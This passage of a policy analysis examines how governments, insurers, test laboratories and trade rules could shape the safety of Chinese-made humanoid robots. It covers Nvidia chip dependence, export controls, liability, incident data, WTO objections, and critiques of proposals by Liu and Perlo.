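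Digital television shows the same pattern among poorer countries. Cuba adopted China's broadcasting standard along with Chinese equipment. Southern African governments had agreed on a European standard, DVB-T2, in 2010. The Chinese company StarTimes then built networks to that standard, including one in Zambia with a Chinese state loan. Brazil chose Japan's system in 2006 but added its own software and a newer video format, and most of South America later adopted the Brazilian version. In these cases, the buyer's existing rules mattered more than the lender's nationality.

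A humanoid costs far less than a railway, so loans will probably matter less than training, spare parts and cloud services. China already runs vocational centres abroad, called Luban Workshops, where students learn on Chinese equipment. The one in Ethiopia teaches industrial robotics. Its graduates may prefer the machines they know, but Ethiopia could still ask for an ISO certificate.

Market size is the main limit on a small country's influence. A manufacturer can ignore a special test that only one small country requires, but would find that harder if ten countries required the same test. Southeast Asian states already have an agreement to accept one another's test results for electrical equipment.

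### Chips, software and parts

Most major Chinese robot makers use Nvidia's products, according to Chang and colleagues. UBTech, Galbot, Unitree, EngineAI and Agibot were among the first companies to receive Jetson Thor, Nvidia's latest computer module for robots. Unitree also trains its robots in Nvidia's simulation software. If Nvidia built a good safety function into these tools, that function could reach Chinese robots faster than a clause written by an ISO committee.

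Nvidia depends on Chinese hardware in turn. The reference humanoid for researchers that NVIDIA (2026) announced in June combines a Jetson Thor with the body of Unitree's H2 Plus. Unitree was due to sell it from late 2026, and the first users are to include Stanford and ETH Zurich. The robot weighs 68 kilograms and stands nearly 1.8 metres tall, so a fall could release about 600 joules. Laboratories that adopt the design will also adopt the way it responds to an emergency stop. The announcement describes a stop on the remote control for "quickly disengaging the robot safely", but does not specify whether the robot then stands, crouches or drops.

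*Balancing robot brawn with robot brains* (2026), in the Chinese magazine Beijing Review, called the partnership a wake-up call for the technology industry. Chinese firms are working to replace Nvidia and have made the most progress with the smaller chips that control movement. *钢铁独角兽，试装中国芯* (彭 and 郑, 2026) reports that Agibot uses some Chinese chips for movement control, joints and communications, and has begun working with several Chinese suppliers of computing power. Another robot maker had a Chinese chip running but was not yet using it in volume. Its founder said the chip differed from Nvidia's mainly in the software and in how well engineers knew it.

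Cost is another reason to switch. UBTech's chairman, Zhou Jian, told the same reporters that foreign chips make up about a third of a robot's parts cost. Zhou has an interest in this argument because UBTech part-owns a company developing a rival chip. A Jetson Thor costs about $3,000 (21,000 yuan) when bought in volume. That is 42% of the price of a 50,000-yuan robot but 7% of the price of a 300,000-yuan one, so the chip's cost matters mainly for cheap models.

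Chinese firms will need at least another year or two to replace Nvidia's robot chips. UBTech's joint venture plans mass production in 2028, according to the industry column *不等英伟达了，机器人公司自己造芯* (半导体产业纵横, 2026). Nvidia plans to release two smaller Thor modules in early 2027, so the new chips will face stronger competition than they would today. The column also ranks the Chinese firm Huixi second to Nvidia in powerful robot chips, with about a fifth of shipments in the first half of 2026. But Agibot is a shareholder in Huixi and its first large customer, so that share is weak evidence of wider demand. ChinaTechNews' *China Deploys First Humanoid Robot Built on Fully Domestic Electronic Architecture* (2026) describes a robot from LimX Dynamics and Kyland with no foreign computing chips. It shows that such a robot is possible, but not yet that it is cheap or as capable as robots that use foreign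 chips.

Washington may try to use Chinese robot makers' dependence on Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia’s Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reported on 30 November that officials were considering limits on Jetson exports but had not decided which models to cover. Congress is also considering at least four bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), though these mainly concern advanced AI processors. A ban would hurt Chinese makers for a while, but it would also end Nvidia's chance to influence their safety software and give them all a reason to finish switching to other chips.

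Allowing a product to be sold on conditions preserves more influence than excluding it. 虎嗅网's *从FCC限制到白宫公告* (2026) reports that the United States has approved a Lightberry robot based on Unitree's G1, after Lightberry promised to replace the sensors, computer and software. Those conditions address security, but a regulator could use the same method to ask for a safer emergency stop. The threat of exclusion puts limited pressure on Unitree itself, which earned only 13.3% of its revenue in the United States in 2025.

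Other countries hold a few bottlenecks as well. Chang and colleagues report that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. No government has tied their sale to a safety standard, and the companies would lose business if one did. Retaliation is a further risk. Chinese makers' share of the mobile robots deployed in the United States rose from about 1% in 2018 to 36% in 2025, according to figures in 任 (2026), *科学家都爱用中国机器人，为何让美国坐立不安？*

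### Test laboratories and mutual recognition

Under a mutual recognition agreement, a laboratory in one country can test products against another country's rules. Each country keeps its own rules, but manufacturers avoid a second round of testing. New Zealand reached such an agreement with China in 2008 for electrical and electronic goods, so approved New Zealand bodies can certify these goods for the Chinese market. A similar agreement for humanoids could give a small country with one excellent laboratory a role in certifying Chinese robots.

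Recognition requires trust in the other side's regulator, and politics can end it. The electrical safety part of a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States never worked because the American workplace regulator insisted on approving laboratories itself. In May 2021, after talks on a broader treaty with Switzerland had stalled, the EU stopped recognising Swiss assessments of new medical devices. Swiss manufacturers then needed a representative in the EU, even though their devices had not changed.

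The technical obstacle is at least as large. If two laboratories push a humanoid until it falls, their force measurements could differ as much as the German and Korean teams' pain thresholds did. Before recognising each other's results, countries should send one robot to several laboratories and compare the measurements. This would cost little, and a laboratory that organised it would have a strong claim to write the test method.

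### Insurers and product liability

Insurers can push manufacturers to change a design without a new law. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, began crashing cars so that only the front corner hit a barrier. Only three of the first 11 models earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers redesigned their cars because buyers read the ratings, and most new models later did well on the test.

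Car insurers had decades of claims to show which crashes killed people, but nobody has comparable records for humanoid robots. Several Chinese insurers have sold policies for humanoids since 2025, so Chinese companies may hold the first useful claims data.

Premiums alone may also be too small to change how robots are designed. The warehouse in the earlier example has 100 robots and 50 falls a year. If one fall in 100 injures somebody and the average claim is $60,000, the expected cost is 0.5 × $60,000 = $30,000 a year, or $300 per robot. A robot that fell half as often would save its owner $150 a year, which would not pay for much redesign. An insurer that refused to cover any robot without a fall test would have far more effect than one that offered a discount.

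Lawsuits can produce larger sums, but collecting them from a foreign maker is slow. American homeowners began suing over defective Chinese plasterboard in 2009, but the manufacturer Taishan at first ignored the courts and agreed to pay $248 million only in 2019. The EU's new liability rules reduce this problem by letting an injured person claim against the importer or the maker's representative in the EU. This gives importers a reason to ask for test results before they sign a contract. An importer with few assets could still go bankrupt after one serious accident, unless the law also required it to carry insurance.

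### Open-source software and incident data

Anyone can contribute to an open-source project, so a country can influence robot software without a vote on standards or robot factories of its own. Singapore's hospitals, for example, needed robots from different makers to share lifts and corridors, and the government helped pay for coordination software that became Open-RMF, which developers elsewhere now use. Contributions only have influence if people use them, however, and, like encryption in ROS 2, a safe setting that slows a robot down may go unused unless it is the default.

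Money spent on accident records may buy more influence. In June 2021 the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and a year later began publishing the data. Researchers could then study crashes that companies had kept to themselves. But companies withheld some descriptions as confidential, and the reports did not include the distance driven, so nobody could calculate reliable accident rates from them.

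A medium-sized country could produce useful safety data on humanoids by recording their operating hours as well as their accidents. For example, 500 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would log a million hours. At one fall per 10,000 hours, they would fall about 100 times, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 20%. Good fall data from a few hospitals and warehouses could spread as widely as the Mainz pain limits did, provided the operators let outsiders check it.

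### Objecting at the World Trade Organization

A government that dislikes another's product rule can challenge it before it takes effect. Suppose China drafts its proposed mandatory ethics standard and requires every humanoid to carry an identity code from a Chinese registry. The process would normally run as follows:

1. China notifies WTO members of the draft and allows about 60 days for comments.
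2. A foreign maker asks its government to object. The government might propose that China also accept codes from registries abroad.
3. If China does not change the draft, the government raises a "specific trade concern" at the committee on technical barriers to trade, which normally meets three times a year. Other countries can support it.
4. China answers in front of the other members. The committee has no power to rule on the matter.
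5. The objecting government can then start a formal dispute.

Publicity and joint pressure have sometimes led a government to suspend its rules. In early 2015 the United States, the EU and Japan objected to Chinese rules that would have required banks to buy "secure and controllable" technology. China suspended the rules that April, but similar demands reappeared in its later cybersecurity laws. Even persistent complaints can achieve little. WTO members have raised the EU's chemicals law, REACH, at dozens of meetings, but its main requirements remain in force.

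Formal disputes have more force but take years. Canada and Mexico complained to the WTO in 2008 about American rules on labelling the origin of meat. Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork in December 2015, after the WTO had authorised about $1 billion a year in retaliation. Disputes have been a weaker tool since December 2019, because the WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases. A losing government can now block a ruling by appealing, unless both sides have accepted a substitute procedure. China and the EU have done so, but the United States has not.

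This treaty also does not cover much of what gives Chinese robot standards their force. It excludes specifications that governments write for their own purchases, and China has not joined the separate WTO agreement that opens public purchasing to foreign firms. A foreign maker could therefore challenge a mandatory safety standard, but not a city tender that favours robots with a high Chinese grade.

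### Is governance lag the main risk?

All these methods depend on governments noticing a problem in time. Liu (2026) argues in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that this is the central difficulty. Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, defines governance lag as the delay between a measurable change in the use of robots and an institutional response able to deal with its effects. Liu argues that this lag determines whether anyone detects job losses, accidents or concentrated market power before they become hard to reverse, but does not claim that slow government always does more harm than lost jobs.

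Liu divides the lag into three parts. Governments may be slow to see where robots work and which tasks they take over, then slow to act, and help may be slow to reach the people affected. Unemployment figures give poor warning because a warehouse worker can keep a job while robots take over half its tasks.

The proposed remedies are regular reports on deployment, duties for each firm based on what it controls, automatic reviews when thresholds are crossed, and funds for affected workers. In Liu's warehouse example, a review starts if robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. A review also starts if one platform controls over half of a region's automated warehouse capacity. Liu presents these numbers as untested illustrations.

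The first threshold would need a minimum size. A small warehouse that went from two robots to three would raise its robot hours by 50%. If it also lost a customer and cut workers' hours by 12%, it would face a review even though the robots had displaced nobody. More seriously for safety, the example records accidents, but no number of them starts a review. A threshold for injuries or falls per 10,000 robot hours would be simple to add.

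Liu suggests tying the reporting duty to market access and the place of use, which suits the powers of importing countries. Kenya or Brazil could require the reports without controlling the factory, the chip or the software. As with special tests, a country with a small market would do better to use the same reporting form as its neighbours.

The argument is less convincing as a ranking of risks. Liu concedes that there is little direct evidence on the spread of general-purpose robots. Speed also does not guarantee good rules. MIIT's humanoid committee issued its first standards within a year, but it included no trade union or consumer group. A faster committee with the same membership would make the same omissions sooner. For technical standards, who takes part and what they measure seem at least as important as the delay.

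### Testing the 2025 policy options

Perlo and colleagues made five recommendations in September 2025. They studied only American, EU and British policy, so they did not consider what a country without its own robot laboratories could do. The table compares each option with the limits described above.

| Recommendation | Who could act on it now | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| More safety research | Any country that can fund a laboratory | New results may take years to change a standard |
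| Certification before deployment | Importing countries and large buyers | No finished test for falls, and frequent software updates |
| Industry standards that require "black box" recorders | Buyers, through contracts | Makers may control access to the records |
| Clearer liability | National parliaments | Foreign makers may have no local assets |
| Help for displaced workers | National governments | Little data on which tasks robots have taken over |

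Certification is the most demanding of the five. Perlo and colleagues want each robot to come with a document that describes its training data, its safety results and the settings it was designed for. Governments could then restrict the robot to those settings, so an owner who wanted to move a humanoid from a closed warehouse to a shop would need a new approval. An importer could accept a certificate from abroad, but should ask for the test results behind it and for notice of any update that affects balance.

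The black box is easier to introduce, since a hospital or warehouse can demand one in its next contract. It would store the robot's sensor data and, if possible, its reasoning from the minutes before an accident. Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that the recordings create a privacy risk and another target for hackers. Keeping only the last few minutes of data on the robot would reduce both risks. The contract should also let an independent investigator read the recording, because if only the maker can decode it, the maker could decide what the evidence means.

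Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024, which makes a named company responsible for a vehicle while it drives itself, is a possible model for liability. A similar rule could make one company responsible for a humanoid's movements, whether the fault lay in the body, the model or an update. For an imported robot, that company would need a local office and enough insurance to pay a claim. A large maker could easily meet these conditions, but a start-up might have to sell through a bigger distributor.
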